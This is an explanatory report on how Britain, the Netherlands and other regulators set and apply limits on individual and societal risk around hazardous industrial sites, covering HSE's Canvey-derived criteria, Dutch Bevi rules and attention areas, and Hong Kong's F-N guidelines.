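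In 1988 HSE applied this reasoning to a whole programme of modern reactors and concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across all of them, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had replaced the programme-wide limit with one for each plant, because nobody knew what risks future designs would carry and the government would in practice approve stations one at a time. The change made the limit usable, but it let the total risk rise with every new station. HSE recognised this and wrote that the risk from the whole family of plants mattered, not only the risk from one.

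### How Canvey became a number for every site

In 1991 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances completed a study that extended the ministers' judgement to dangerous goods on roads, railways and in ports. HSE summarised its method a year later. The committee took the Canvey risk as a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents with 500 deaths, and drew a criterion line through that point with a slope of −1. Any port or transport route whose curve rose above the line exposed its neighbours to more risk than the people of Canvey had to bear. A second line, a thousand times lower, marked negligible risk.

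For places that handled less than Canvey, the committee set a lower "scrutiny level" in proportion to the tonnage of dangerous substances they handled. A port with a tenth of Canvey's tonnage had a scrutiny level ten times lower than the Canvey line. A risk above this level was not automatically intolerable, but it called for a special study of whether the operators had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. The committee calculated a national scrutiny level in the same way, but could not decide whether any national total should count as intolerable.

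HSE admitted that this involved a good deal of "reading across" from one hazard to another. It defended the practice by arguing that the hazards were similar and that public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had examined the Canvey work closely. That defence is fair for ports and tank farms but weaker for the comparison with nuclear accidents, where most of the deaths would come years later from cancer.

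In 2001 HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the framework from nuclear power to all the industries HSE regulated. It kept the same limits on individual risk. For societal risk, it proposed treating the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It again traced this limit to Canvey and cited the endorsement by the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances.

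The number of deaths had changed, however, from 500 to 50. On the committee's line, accidents with 50 or more deaths could happen once in 500 years, so the 2001 criterion is ten times stricter. HSE doesn't mention the difference in its account of the criterion. One possible and sensible reason is that the Canvey figure covered a whole group of installations, whereas the 2001 criterion applies to a single activity, such as one company's units at one location, a pipeline or a railway line. Whatever the reason, ministers' acceptance of the Canvey risk doesn't by itself justify the figure of 50.

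HSE warned that its criteria are guidelines to interpret with common sense. It said the societal criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The criterion applies particularly to hazards that society has some choice about, such as a large chemical works whose operator wants to keep running it beside a housing estate.

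### Why the individual limits "rarely bite"

HSE had accident figures to support its remark that the individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying (including offshore oil and gas), 1 in 21,438 in construction, and 1 in 388,565 in services. Even the highest of these risks was about one-thirteenth of the limit for workers.

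These are averages over whole industries, though, and HSE had already explained to Barnes why an average is a poor test. In 1992 it named roofworkers, miners at the coalface and offshore oil workers among the groups whose risk was probably near 1 in 1,000. The construction average hides a roofer's risk because it also covers site managers and electricians. The figures show that the limit seldom threatens an entire industry, but it could still matter to a small group within one.

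HSE's other reason is political. Risks as high as the limits bring public concern, which often influences the decision far more than the number does. The limits therefore rule out only a few extreme cases, and the ALARP duty governs the rest. Neighbours of chemical sites have another protection, which begins at a much lower level of risk.

### Zones on a map

HSE dates its advice to planning authorities, usually the local council, back to 1972. It applies stricter figures to proposed buildings than to existing ones because refusing permission for an unbuilt house costs little compared with making a working plant safer.

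HSE draws three contours around each site, where a typical resident has a yearly chance of 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million of receiving a "dangerous dose" or worse. A dangerous dose of gas, heat or blast causes severe distress to everyone exposed, sends some to hospital and kills about 1 in 100. The boundary of the inner zone is more than ten times as strict as the 1 in 10,000 limit on the yearly risk of death, because 10 in a million is a tenth of that limit and most people who receive a dangerous dose would survive it. The outermost contour marks the consultation distance, within which the planning authority must ask HSE's advice on certain kinds of development.

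HSE then sorts each proposal into one of four levels of sensitivity, and reads its advice from a table:

| Development | Inner zone (above 10 in a million) | Middle zone (1 to 10 in a million) | Outer zone (0.3 to 1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, such as a factory | Does not advise against | Does not advise against | Does not advise against |
| Level 2, such as houses | Advises against | Does not advise against | Does not advise against |
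| Level 3, such as a primary school or old people's home | Advises against | Advises against | Does not advise against |
| Level 4, such as a football ground or large hospital | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

The levels take some account of societal risk, because a large development usually moves up one level. Offices, for example, move from level 1 to level 2 if any building holds 100 people or more, or has three or more occupied storeys. In 1992 HSE used a supermarket to explain the reasoning. No shopper spends long enough there to run much risk, but an accident on a busy afternoon would be a disaster. HSE therefore treated 100 shoppers, or 25 hotel guests, as equivalent to ten houses.

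The levels depend only on the people the new building would bring. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), a paper by a member of HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate, confirms that the advice ignores the number of people already living nearby. The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards had endorsed part of this policy, agreeing that HSE should not soften its advice on a new development just because other houses already stood closer to the plant. But HSE also doesn't treat the people in those houses as a reason to advise against the development.

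The homes for 900 people at the imaginary chlorine site stand where the risk is 1 in a million, on the boundary between the middle and outer zones. If HSE treated them as lying in the outer zone, it would not advise against them, even if the estate's size raised it to level 3. Its advice would be the same whether 90 people or 9,000 already lived there. HSE acknowledged this difficulty in 1992, when it wrote that each development added very little to the national total, but that uncontrolled developments would eventually add a significant amount together. It sometimes calculated societal risk before and after a new supermarket as extra information, but it had no criterion for judging the results.

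HSE's advice also does not bind the planning authority, which makes the decision. However, an English court held in 1999 that authorities should give great weight to the views of bodies such as HSE. HSE receives about 3,000 consultations a year through its planning software and advises against fewer than 300 of them. If a council in England or Wales intends to grant permission against HSE's advice, HSE has 21 days to consider asking ministers to take over ("call in") the decision. It asks only in cases of exceptional concern.

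### Fifty sites over the line

HSE could test its societal criterion on existing plants once operators had to estimate how many people an accident might harm. From 1999, the COMAH regulations required this of the larger sites, as part of a safety report. HSE used that information to estimate societal risk around every COMAH site in Britain. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion.

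The count is approximate. HSE must base its societal risk calculations on the largest quantity of each substance that a site's planning consent allows, and many sites may hold less. The quick methods it gave its inspectors also have considerable uncertainties. But by the 2001 standard, a risk above the criterion was intolerable, which raised the question of what HSE would do about these sites.

*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (SPC/Permissioning/37), which instructs inspectors, stated that HSE's policy was "not to enforce risk reduction for risks which are purely societally based". HSE hoped that operators would make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones when old plant reached the end of its life and they could replace it with safer equipment. By contrast, an operator who put one person above the individual limit had to act almost regardless of cost. The top band of societal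 risk was labelled "uncomfortably high" rather than "intolerable", the label for the top band of individual risk.

Inspectors still used societal risk to decide how thorough an operator's analysis had to be. To do this, HSE drew a line with a slope of −1 through the 50-death criterion and converted it into a potential loss of life (PLL). The result, 75,000, makes sense as a number of deaths per million years. On this line, the frequency is 1 in 100 a year for accidents with one or more deaths, half that for two or more, a third for three or more, and so on. Adding these frequencies up to 1,000 deaths gives about 0.075 deaths a year, or one every 13 years. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per life, removing all that risk would be worth about £124,000 a year before any allowance for gross disproportion. Reasonably practicable improvements were therefore quite likely to exist at such sites,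 and HSE was choosing not to compel them where societal risk was the only ground.

HSE gave no reason for the policy in the circular. A plausible reason is that an operator may exceed the societal criterion without changing its operations, because the council has allowed development up to the site fence. Industry made this complaint when the government asked for views.

### The attempt to change planning

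HSE consulted on *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk* (CD212) from 2 April to 2 July 2007, on behalf of a task group from several government departments. Almost 5,000 people downloaded the paper, and HSE received 94 replies, including 18 from local authorities, 17 from employers and 12 from industry associations.

Of the 76 respondents who answered the question, 97% thought societal risk should play a part in controlling major hazard sites. Almost all (96% of 77) wanted planning authorities to take it into account, and 89% of 74 wanted HSE to advise on it for individual proposals. Some respondents hoped this would guard against a gradual build-up of population. Others worried that the calculations were too imprecise for decisions about a particular site, or that HSE lacked the staff.

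These percentages overstate how firm the agreement was. Some respondents were disappointed that the paper gave so little detail about possible solutions, and a principle is easier to support before anyone has attached a limit or a cost to it. When HSE asked whether operators, developers and others should share the cost of extra safety measures that would let a development go ahead, support fell to 60% of 68 respondents. Most thought that whoever caused the increase in risk should pay. Industry respondents said it was unfair to penalise operators for decisions that planners and developers had made.

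HSE published its conclusions in January 2008. That July the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board called for an immediate, wide-ranging review of planning around all major hazard sites. It wanted a QRA of each site to replace the generic method then used around fuel depots. It also wanted the risk of death to replace the dangerous dose, so that planning advice and COMAH safety reports would use the same measure of risk.

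The Board proposed that HSE develop limits on tolerable societal risk for national agreement, and that councils decide within those limits on expert advice. It expected change to take up to five years, and conceded that places where building had already happened would need separate treatment. Det Norske Veritas, a consultancy the Board had commissioned, concluded that such a system was feasible around flammable storage sites and noted that other European countries used one.

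HSE was by then designing trials with three volunteer councils and seven hazardous sites. O'Donnell describes a scheme that compared each site's F-N curve with a set of lines, giving no extra weight to large accidents. If a curve was well above the top line, HSE would advise firmly against further building. HSE expected to consider proposals out to twice the usual consultation distance, since a big enough development could matter even where each resident's risk was very low. It also tried a map that divided the area into one-hectare squares and coloured a square red if its residents' PLL exceeded 0.01 deaths a year, so that a council could see which land was already too full.

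HSE planned to introduce the system in 2010/11 if other government departments agreed. This condition mattered because O'Donnell expected that the new advice could restrict building, while the task group's objectives included freeing land for housing and creating conditions for industry to invest, as well as protecting people living near hazardous sites.

### What the rules say now

HSE's published planning method still uses the three contours of individual risk and still measures harm by the dangerous dose. HSE says its software uses the same method as in 2002. The most recent change it lists, from April 2025, adds cycle paths, bridleways and footpaths to one of the categories. HSE says the method "does not deal with" incremental development around major hazard sites. The method also does not include the core of the Board's proposal, a societal limit that councils would apply to planning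 decisions.

Some smaller changes followed Buncefield. HSE added a further zone around large petrol depots, extending 150 metres from the low walls that surround the tanks, and it examines proposals inside that zone case by case. Under national planning guidance for England, councils should watch for development gradually spreading into the zones, including large schemes that developers have split into small applications to avoid consultation, and should consult HSE when they see it. HSE also considers cumulative development and the number of people exposed when it decides whether to request call-in, but it gives no numerical limit for either.

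These provisions give officials a reason to consider societal risk but no numerical limit. Most of the responsibility falls on councils, which have no F-N curve to consult when they receive the latest in a series of applications.

HSE's position on enforcement against existing sites is less clear. It has withdrawn the circular that ruled out enforcing against purely societal risk, and the withdrawal notice lists no replacement. It has also withdrawn the companion circular, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. In June 2026 HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* referred operators to HSE's general explanation of ALARP.

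The general duty covers risks to the public without distinguishing individual from societal risk, so withdrawing the circulars might leave inspectors freer to act. But HSE could equally have withdrawn them to tidy up old guidance, without changing what inspectors do. An operator whose site lies above the 50-death criterion cannot tell from these documents whether the withdrawal gave inspectors more freedom or changed nothing.

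## How did the Netherlands come to set both limits, and what has it changed?

HSE's societal criterion has only ever been guidance. The Netherlands went further in 2004 and regulated both individual and societal risk by decree, but it made only the individual limit binding. An authority could approve a plant or a housing estate above the societal line if it explained why. Since 2024 Dutch councils have worked mainly from maps of how far the effects of an accident could reach.

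### Why a crowded country wanted numbers

Chemical plants and homes stand close together in the Netherlands. Oostendorp, Lemkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, trace the early Dutch interest in calculated risk to this shortage of space and to a series of disputes over new technology. One dispute, in 1975, was about whether to let tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbour. Some people imagined a gas cloud exploding with the force of an atomic bomb, and experts wanted figures to make the debate more realistic.

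The country already had some experience using probabilities to manage risk. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, engineers began to design the sea dikes around the yearly chance that the water would rise above them.

Explosions at two plants added urgency. The Dutch company DSM co-owned the one at Flixborough and owned the other, at Beek in the Netherlands, which exploded in 1975. The damage at both sites went far beyond what experts had expected. At a European congress in 1974, Boersma, the Dutch minister for social affairs, had called for methods of quantitative risk analysis (QRA), and a research programme on failure rates and accident effects soon followed. The government published the methods in manuals known as the "coloured books", including the Yellow Book of 1979, on the physical effects of a release, and the Purple Book of 1999, which gave rules for carrying out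 a QRA.

Two studies applied the methods. After HSE's work at Canvey Island, the consultancy Cremer and Warner did a similar study of the Rijnmond, the industrial area around Rotterdam, and published it in 1982. In 1978 the research organisation TNO began a study of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which Dutch drivers were starting to use as a motor fuel. It reported the PLL, individual risk and societal risk for each kind of accident. Oostendorp and colleagues note that individual and societal risk later became the basis of the Dutch legal criteria.

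TNO declined to judge whether the risks were acceptable, because that also depended on economic and environmental questions outside its study. The government instead made that judgement in its policy paper on LPG, sent to parliament in the 1983–84 session, which set norms for both individual and societal risk. *Omgaan met risico's* ("Dealing with risks") developed the norms further in 1989, as an annex to the first national environmental policy plan. Officials then applied the approach to pipelines and to warehouses for chemicals and pesticides. The principle behind this, set out in a parliamentary document from the 1983–84 session, was that the same effect should have the same limit, whatever its source.

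The origin of the Dutch limit on individual risk, 1 in a million a year, is less clear than that of the British limits. Oostendorp and colleagues found many different accounts. Some writers thought that industry should add no more risk than floods, earthquakes and lightning do, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the number was largely symbolic. Other figures circulated in the 1970s. Buschmann, a chemical consultant at the social affairs ministry, started from the flood protection that the dikes provide. If the sea floods the coast once in 10,000 years and kills one resident in a thousand, each resident's risk is 1 in 10 million a year, which Buschmann regarded as negligible. Van Trier proposed 1 in a billion for risks that people had not chosen. The government's figure was lenient by these standards, although it is a hundred times stricter than HSE's limit for members of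 the public.

### The two tests

The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Bevi), a decree that took effect in October 2004, put these norms into law. Much of the reasoning behind it appears in the *Besluit kwaliteitseisen externe veiligheid inrichtingen milieubeheer*, a draft that the environment ministry (VROM) published for comment in February 2002.

The first test concerns localized individual risk, which Dutch law calls location-based risk. The ministry dropped the older term "individual risk" because it suggested that somebody had to be there. The limit value is 1 in a million a year for "vulnerable" buildings. The draft counted most homes as vulnerable, along with schools, day nurseries, hospitals and other buildings for children, the old, the sick or the disabled. It classed shops, hotels, offices, sports grounds and scattered houses as less vulnerable and allowed more exceptions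 for them.

The second test compares the F-N curve with a guide value, F = 0.001/N², for accidents that kill ten or more people. Transport routes have a separate guide value, ten times higher, for each kilometre of the route. The table also shows the British criterion, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, extended at a slope of −1.

| Deaths | Dutch guide value, fixed sites | Dutch guide value, per kilometre of transport route | British criterion, extended |
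|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The Dutch line falls faster because its slope is −2, a choice that has critics of its own.

The calculation counts only people who die as a direct result of the accident, in practice within two or three weeks. Under the 2002 policy, it also excluded road users and people working on an industrial estate intended for hazardous companies. The ministry admitted that the result could therefore understate the real chance of a given number of victims.

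At the imaginary chlorine site, the person in the nearest house has a risk of 1.11 in 10,000 a year, over a hundred times the limit. Under the draft, the authorities would have had three years to bring that below 1 in 100,000, and until 2010 to get it below 1 in a million. The developer's homes for 900 people stand where the risk is exactly 1 in a million, so the limit value would have allowed them.

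On the F-N curve, however, accidents with 100 deaths or more already have a frequency of 1 in a million a year before the new homes are built, ten times the guide value. With the new homes, accidents with 1,000 deaths or more have the same frequency, which is a thousand times the guide value for accidents of that size. The council could still have gone ahead, but it would have had to set out this comparison and give its reasons.

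### Why only one of them binds

In Dutch environmental law, limit values and guide values are both instructions to public authorities, not to companies. Under Bevi, an authority therefore had to apply the location-based limit when it granted a plant its permit and when it approved a plan for building nearby. The societal line was a non-statutory benchmark, weaker than either kind of value, and the law required only that the authority account for the societal risk.

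The principled reason comes from the national environmental policy plan that preceded the draft. Citizens should be able to count on a minimum level of protection where they live, while an authority should openly weigh the chance of an accident with many victims, considering the benefits of the activity and the alternatives. Jongejan later defended a similar position.

The other reason is practical. An official can refuse permission for a house inside the location-based contour, but societal risk has no contour. It can be turned into a maximum number of people per hectare, but Ministerie van VROM expected problems with writing either that maximum or the risk figure itself into the rules of a land-use plan. The cabinet put off the decision on a statutory societal norm until 2003. Bevi took effect in 2004 with requirements for location-based risk but only procedural rules for societal risk.

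The procedure was fairly demanding on paper. Under the draft, an authority had to state how many people lived or worked per hectare around the site, and how much its decision would add to the societal risk, compared with the guide value. It had to describe possible measures to reduce the risk, and say how well the emergency services could respond and people could get themselves to safety. A council that approved a building plan also had to discuss alternatives with a lower societal risk. The authority had to give the regional fire brigade a chance to advise before it made the decision.

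### Enschede

The environment minister had told parliament in 1993 that a decree would come as soon as possible. It stalled for years while officials argued about which level of government should set the norms and how strictly the norms should bind land-use planning.

On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot in a residential part of Enschede blew up. The explosion killed 23 people and flattened much of the neighbourhood. In its response, the cabinet promised a draft decree on hazardous sites by the end of 2001.

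Until then the norms had been policy objectives. Courts used them as a starting point, but it was unclear whether they were binding. The oddest gap involved LPG filling stations, which had to be a certain distance from nearby homes to get a permit, although councils could plan new homes closer than that to an existing station. Bevi closed this gap by applying the same limit to both decisions.

The decree would not have applied to the depot in Enschede, however. The draft excluded fireworks, which had their own decree, and more generally any site whose stocks could explode all at once. For those sites the government preferred an "effect-based" approach, which considers what an explosion could do, regardless of how likely one is. The Enschede explosion therefore gave the government a political reason to pass a decree it had been discussing for years, but no evidence for either of the two tests.

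### What the decree achieved

Most sites never needed a full calculation. The ministry expected standard tables to cover more than 90% of the sites affected. One table gave the distance needed to meet the location-based limit, and another gave the number of people per hectare that met the societal guide value. This made the rules easy to apply, even for small councils with few specialists.

The consultancy Twynstra Gudde carried out the official review of the policy for 2004 to 2012. In *Beleidsdoorlichting externe veiligheid inrichtingen*, Blekemolen, Bos and colleagues (2013) describe it as a synthesis that relied as far as possible on existing evaluations. They left out road, rail, water and pipeline transport. They note that meeting the policy's goals depended on international developments, the state of technology, and the cooperation of companies and local authorities. A review designed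 this way can show whether authorities used the instruments, but it cannot easily show how much the decree itself improved people's safety.

In a letter to parliament, the responsible state secretary, Heijnen, wrote that the number of large incidents had stayed limited partly because of the risk-based approach (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Gezondheid en milieu*, 2023).

The accident record can't settle this. Suppose 1,000 sites each just met the guide value for ten deaths, 1 in 100,000 a year. The expected number of accidents of that size over twenty years would be 0.2. If every site were ten times as dangerous, the expected number would be two, but there would still be about a one in seven chance of none. Twenty years without such an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the sites met the guide value.

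The evidence on the duty to justify societal risk is more direct, and it is unfavourable. A briefing for the state secretary, part of Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Kamerbrief aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), says that the calculations were so complicated that only specialists could understand them, and that administrators mostly did not explain how they had weighed the result. The ministry was defending a replacement, so it had a reason to be hard on the old system. But if the briefing is right, administrators often did not meet the legal requirement that gave the societal line its force.

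### The advice on airports

Schiphol and the smaller Dutch airports also have limits on location-based risk to people on the ground from aircraft crashes. In 2003 the government considered adding a norm for societal risk but decided against it because the crash model was not reliable enough. An advisory body, the Dutch Expert Group Aviation Safety (DEGAS), took up the question in 2011.

DEGAS's *Veiligheid als deel van het geheel* (2011) starts from the point that location-based risk concerns the safety of residents, while societal risk concerns the safety of society as a whole. DEGAS says the Dutch name for societal risk, "group risk", hides this difference. The name suggests a risk to the people in the group, which the location-based figure already describes in full.

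Its second point is that relevant crash data are scarce. Aircraft crash so rarely that a model of where they come down has to use accidents from all over the world, and many of those, such as flights into mountains, are irrelevant to the Netherlands. From a set of more than 1,600 accidents, 75 were usable, and 66 of those happened on or close to the runway. That left nine to show where aircraft come down in the surrounding area, which is too few to build or test a precise model. DEGAS concluded that contours of 1 in a million or lower might hardly differ from a random scatter once they were some distance from the airport.

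DEGAS therefore advised the government to adopt something like the British public safety zones, rough triangles at the ends of each runway where new building is forbidden. At the largest airports they are about 350 metres wide and 3,500 metres long. DEGAS thought the government should publish the risk figures for areas beyond the zones but not base policy on them. It advised against any societal norm for aviation, and urged restraint with the existing limits on building density around airports, which it regarded as in effect a societal norm.

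The advice is persuasive about airports but gives little reason to reject the same test at chemical sites. DEGAS itself said that a fixed LPG installation can be modelled well, with data that analysts can check. For airports, the difficulty it describes is predicting where an aircraft will crash. A model that cannot do this may still give a fair idea of how often an aircraft will hit a suburb, so the case against a national estimate of societal risk is weaker than the case against a detailed map.

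DEGAS also criticised Dutch policy on societal risk in general. It found that the Dutch line was far stricter than the British one and that no public debate had explained why. It understated the difference for fixed sites, because it started the Dutch line at 1 in 10,000 a year for ten deaths, which is the value for transport. It also complained that the Dutch norm, unlike HSE's approach, ignored how useful an activity was.

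That complaint is only partly right. The formula has no term for usefulness, but it was not a limit, and the policy behind Bevi told authorities to consider benefits and alternatives when justifying a decision to exceed it. DEGAS conceded that authorities often did so but doubted that they did it systematically, and the 2023 briefing suggests that this doubt was reasonable.

### From a graph to a map

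On 1 January 2024 the Environment and Planning Act (*Omgevingswet*) replaced much of Dutch planning and environmental law. The rules on hazardous sites are now in a decree under that act, the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*, which keeps the location-based limit. Nobody may build homes, schools or hospitals where the risk is higher than 1 in a million a year.

The societal half changed. Both houses of parliament had asked for something simpler than the societal-risk calculation, something that citizens and local politicians could use. The result is the "attention area" (*aandachtsgebied*), the zone in which an accident could leave people inside buildings insufficiently protected unless extra measures are taken. There are three kinds, for fire, explosion and toxic gas. *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan*, from IPLO, the government's information service on the act, describes them as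 shells around the source, with fire reaching the least far and gas the furthest. The areas apply automatically, so a council does not have to designate them.

For companies and pipelines, analysts calculate the size of each area. For transport routes, the distances are fixed at 30 metres for fire, 200 for explosion and 300 for gas, because the source moves and its position is hard to predict. Gas clouds from a fixed site can travel very far, so for building plans the area stops at 1,500 metres. The full area still appears on a public online map, and authorities consider it when deciding on permits.

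An explanatory note on the new procedure, *Toelichting Stappenplan groepsrisico binnen aandachtsgebieden*, leaves the council to decide whether it wants new buildings inside an attention area. If it does, it has to consider how to protect the additional people. The ministry wants councils to think first about layout, such as where the buildings go, and only then about construction and about telling residents what to do, for example to go indoors and shut the windows in a gas leak. The rules apply only to new developments and make few measures compulsory.

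So the duty to consider societal risk remains, but it is no longer based on a comparison with the F-N line. Councils may still calculate the risk. A local text in Gemeenteblad (2026), the official gazette for municipalities, defines "calculated societal risk" as the result of the nationally prescribed methods. How much a council knows about the total number of people at risk now depends partly on its own policy.

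The imaginary council deciding whether to approve 900 new homes would now have an easier task, but it would learn less. If the homes were within 1,500 metres of the chlorine tank, it would see that they lay in the gas-cloud area. It might then ask for ventilation that residents could switch off, which would probably save more lives than a paragraph about an F-N curve. But an attention area does not include a frequency or a number of deaths. The map would not show that the worst accident could now kill 1,000 people instead of 100, or that the previous eight applications had already added most of those people.

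### What the critics say

The attention areas had broad support until analysts calculated how large they were. Industry and the associations of provinces and municipalities then objected to the size of the areas and to the plan to show them to the public. The chemical industry's association took the matter to the state secretary, who ordered a review.

The critics' main demand was that attention areas stop where the location-based risk falls below 1 in 100 million a year, arguing that the areas should cover only risks that matter. The regional safety authorities and health services accepted the idea only on certain conditions.

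The state secretary refused the cut-off after commissioning a study of the consequences. At roughly a third of companies, the 1 in 100 million contour lay inside the company's fence or just beyond it. With the cut-off, councils near those companies would have had nothing to consider, although an accident could still reach the surrounding area. The ministry argued that a council needs to see the full reach of an accident, even an unlikely one, because a different layout might make the whole area safer at little cost.

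Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on how councils use the map. If they use it to find cheap improvements, showing very unlikely accidents does little harm. If it frightens them into refusing permission for homes, the country gives up housing to avoid a risk that is a hundredth of what its own law permits. The ministry was worried enough about alarming people that it promised to use neutral colours that fade with distance from the source.

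Industry also lost an argument about ventilation. The size of a gas-cloud area depends on how fast outside air gets into a building, and companies wanted the calculation to assume an ordinary house. The ministry followed the advice of RIVM, the national institute for public health, and used the higher rates found in schools and hospitals, where many people cannot easily save themselves. The new calculation also considers how long people breathe the gas, not just its concentration. As a result, some areas grew and others shrank.

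### Different law, similar outcomes

Ben Ale compared risk regulation in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands in *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005) and found that the outcomes were similar although the law differed.

This is surprising on paper, because Britain's limit for members of the public is a hundred times higher than the Dutch one, and its societal criterion for accidents with 100 deaths is a thousand times higher. But the British limit mostly concerns plants that already exist. HSE's planning zones are much stricter about new houses, so the risk of death there is closer to the Dutch limit than the two limits imply. Neither country enforced its societal criterion, so the difference between those figures matters less than it seems to.

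Ale wrote only a year after Bevi took effect, when Dutch authorities still had years to deal with existing sites, so the comparison is little help in judging the decree's later effects. Since 2024 the two planning systems have become more alike. Councils in both countries now receive a map of zones around a hazardous site but no national figure for how many people may live inside them.

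## Do other regulators use both limits?

Many of the regulators that express risk in numbers limit both individual and societal risk, as Britain and the Netherlands did. The number of countries that do this overstates the support for it, though, because regulators copy each other. Hong Kong takes most of the quantities that make a site "hazardous" from British regulations of 1982, and Ireland draws its criterion line through HSE's point at 50 deaths. Regimes that left out one limit are better evidence, because they show what the regulator had to do without or replace.

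In Europe, limits on individual risk are far more common than F-N lines. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency compared seven EU countries in 2009. It found that those with numerical criteria agreed on an individual limit of about 1 in a million a year for ordinary residents. Only the Netherlands and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, had a criterion for societal risk.

| Regime | Individual risk per year | Societal risk |
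|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, hazardous sites | 1 in 100,000 | F-N lines, with a cut-off at 1,000 deaths |
| Flanders | 1 in a million for residents | F-N line, 1 in 10,000 for ten or more deaths |
| New South Wales | 1 in a million for homes | "Indicative" F-N lines |
| Ireland, 2026 draft | 1 in a million near new sites | F-N lines and a cap on expected deaths |
| British nuclear sites | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 for 100 or more deaths |
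| Australian and US Army dams | 1 in 10,000 for existing dams | F-N line |
| Switzerland | No numerical limit | F-N lines from ten deaths |
| Germany | No numerical limit | No numerical limit |
| US reactors | Average of 1 in 2 million within a mile | Average of 1 in 500,000 within ten miles |
| Dutch flood defences | 1 in 100,000 | Check on large death tolls, with no fixed line |

### Hong Kong's cut-off at a thousand deaths

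Hong Kong has nearly 7,000 people per square kilometre of land, and many of them live near tanks of chlorine or liquefied petroleum gas. The government set up a committee to control such sites in 1986 and adopted interim risk guidelines a few years later. *The Environment*, an account from the time, describes a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on anyone's risk of death and a "risk aversion" approach to accidents that might kill many people.

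The interim guidelines covered only new sites, expansions and new buildings nearby. The current ones, from 1993, also apply to existing sites. According to the Hong Kong Planning Department, they consist of the same individual limit and two lines on an F-N graph. The upper line falls from 1 in 1,000 a year at one death to 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths. The lower line is a hundred times stricter. Operators whose curves lie between the two must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

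The graph has a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths. Accidents of that size must be rarer than 1 in a billion a year, a frequency that officials treat as effectively impossible. In *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020), two officials of the Environmental Protection Department explain that the cut-off is there to keep hazardous sites and dense housing apart.

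Before the homes for 900 people are built, the imaginary chlorine site's curve lies between Hong Kong's two lines. With the homes, an accident with 1,000 deaths has a frequency of 1 in a million a year, a thousand times what the cut-off allows. The new residents' individual risk is only a tenth of the limit, so the societal guideline alone would stop the development.

Hong Kong also directly controls the population around hazardous sites. The committee considers any proposal that would add residents or workers to the zone around a site, and it normally rejects sizable developments.

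According to Hung and Lee, hazardous sites exposed about 83,000 people to more than the individual limit in 1987. The number fell to about 1,500 by 1995, rose to 8,000 in the late 1990s as water works used more chlorine, and reached zero in 2000. The government had moved oil and explosives depots away from the city and fitted water works with equipment to absorb leaking chlorine. Hung and Lee are officials describing their own government's work. They report that every site now meets the guidelines, but they give no similar history for societal risk. Moving a depot reduces both kinds of risk, so the record can't show how much the F-N lines contributed.

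A court case tested how complete the calculations had to be. In 2002 the government approved an aviation fuel depot for the airport. A nearby steel mill objected that the risk assessment had left out the sudden loss of a tank's entire contents, which could send fuel over the containment wall and kill people at the mill. The assessors had judged this too unlikely to calculate, but the brief for the study had called for every scenario that might cause deaths, with both individual and societal results. The mill lost twice before the Court of Final Appeal ruled for it in 2006 and quashed the permit.

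Hong Kong has been slower to settle a societal limit for landslides. *Landslide Risk Management and the Role of Quantitative Risk Assessment Techniques*, a 2025 note from the government's Geotechnical Engineering Office, still calls its societal criteria for natural hillsides "interim". The note offers two versions of the F-N graph, and the office intends to choose between them after a trial period. The preferred version has no region of broadly acceptable risk, so the duty to consider further precautions remains however low the calculated risk is.

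### Flanders, New South Wales and Ireland

The Flemish societal line has the same steep slope as the Dutch one but is ten times higher. It allows a yearly chance of up to 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills ten or more people. Flanders also sets stricter individual limits for schools, hospitals and nursing homes.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency points out that a country with a societal criterion doesn't need to treat crowded places like vulnerable buildings, as British planning advice does, because the F-N line already protects crowds. By this reasoning, Britain's planning levels partly substitute for a societal limit.

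*Risk Criteria for Land Use Safety Planning* (NSW Department of Planning, 2011) sets individual risk limits by land use in New South Wales, Australia. These include 1 in 2 million a year for hospitals and schools, 1 in a million for homes, and 1 in 20,000 for industrial land. Its F-N lines for societal risk are only "indicative". Guidance on the NSW Planning Portal also applies these criteria to proposals to rezone land near high-pressure pipelines, so planners can use them before anyone designs a building.

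A recent New Zealand case looks much like the imaginary developer's. In her *Statement of Evidence* (2026) on Hutt City's new district plan, the risk consultant Jenny Polich described studies of two sites at Seaview. The sites broadly met the numerical criteria for the present use of the land. The societal risk was not intolerable, but it could increase if more people came to live or work nearby. Polich managed the studies for the sites' operators and has often given evidence for oil and gas companies. Operators have an interest in keeping housing away from their sites, so her warning deserves some caution, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

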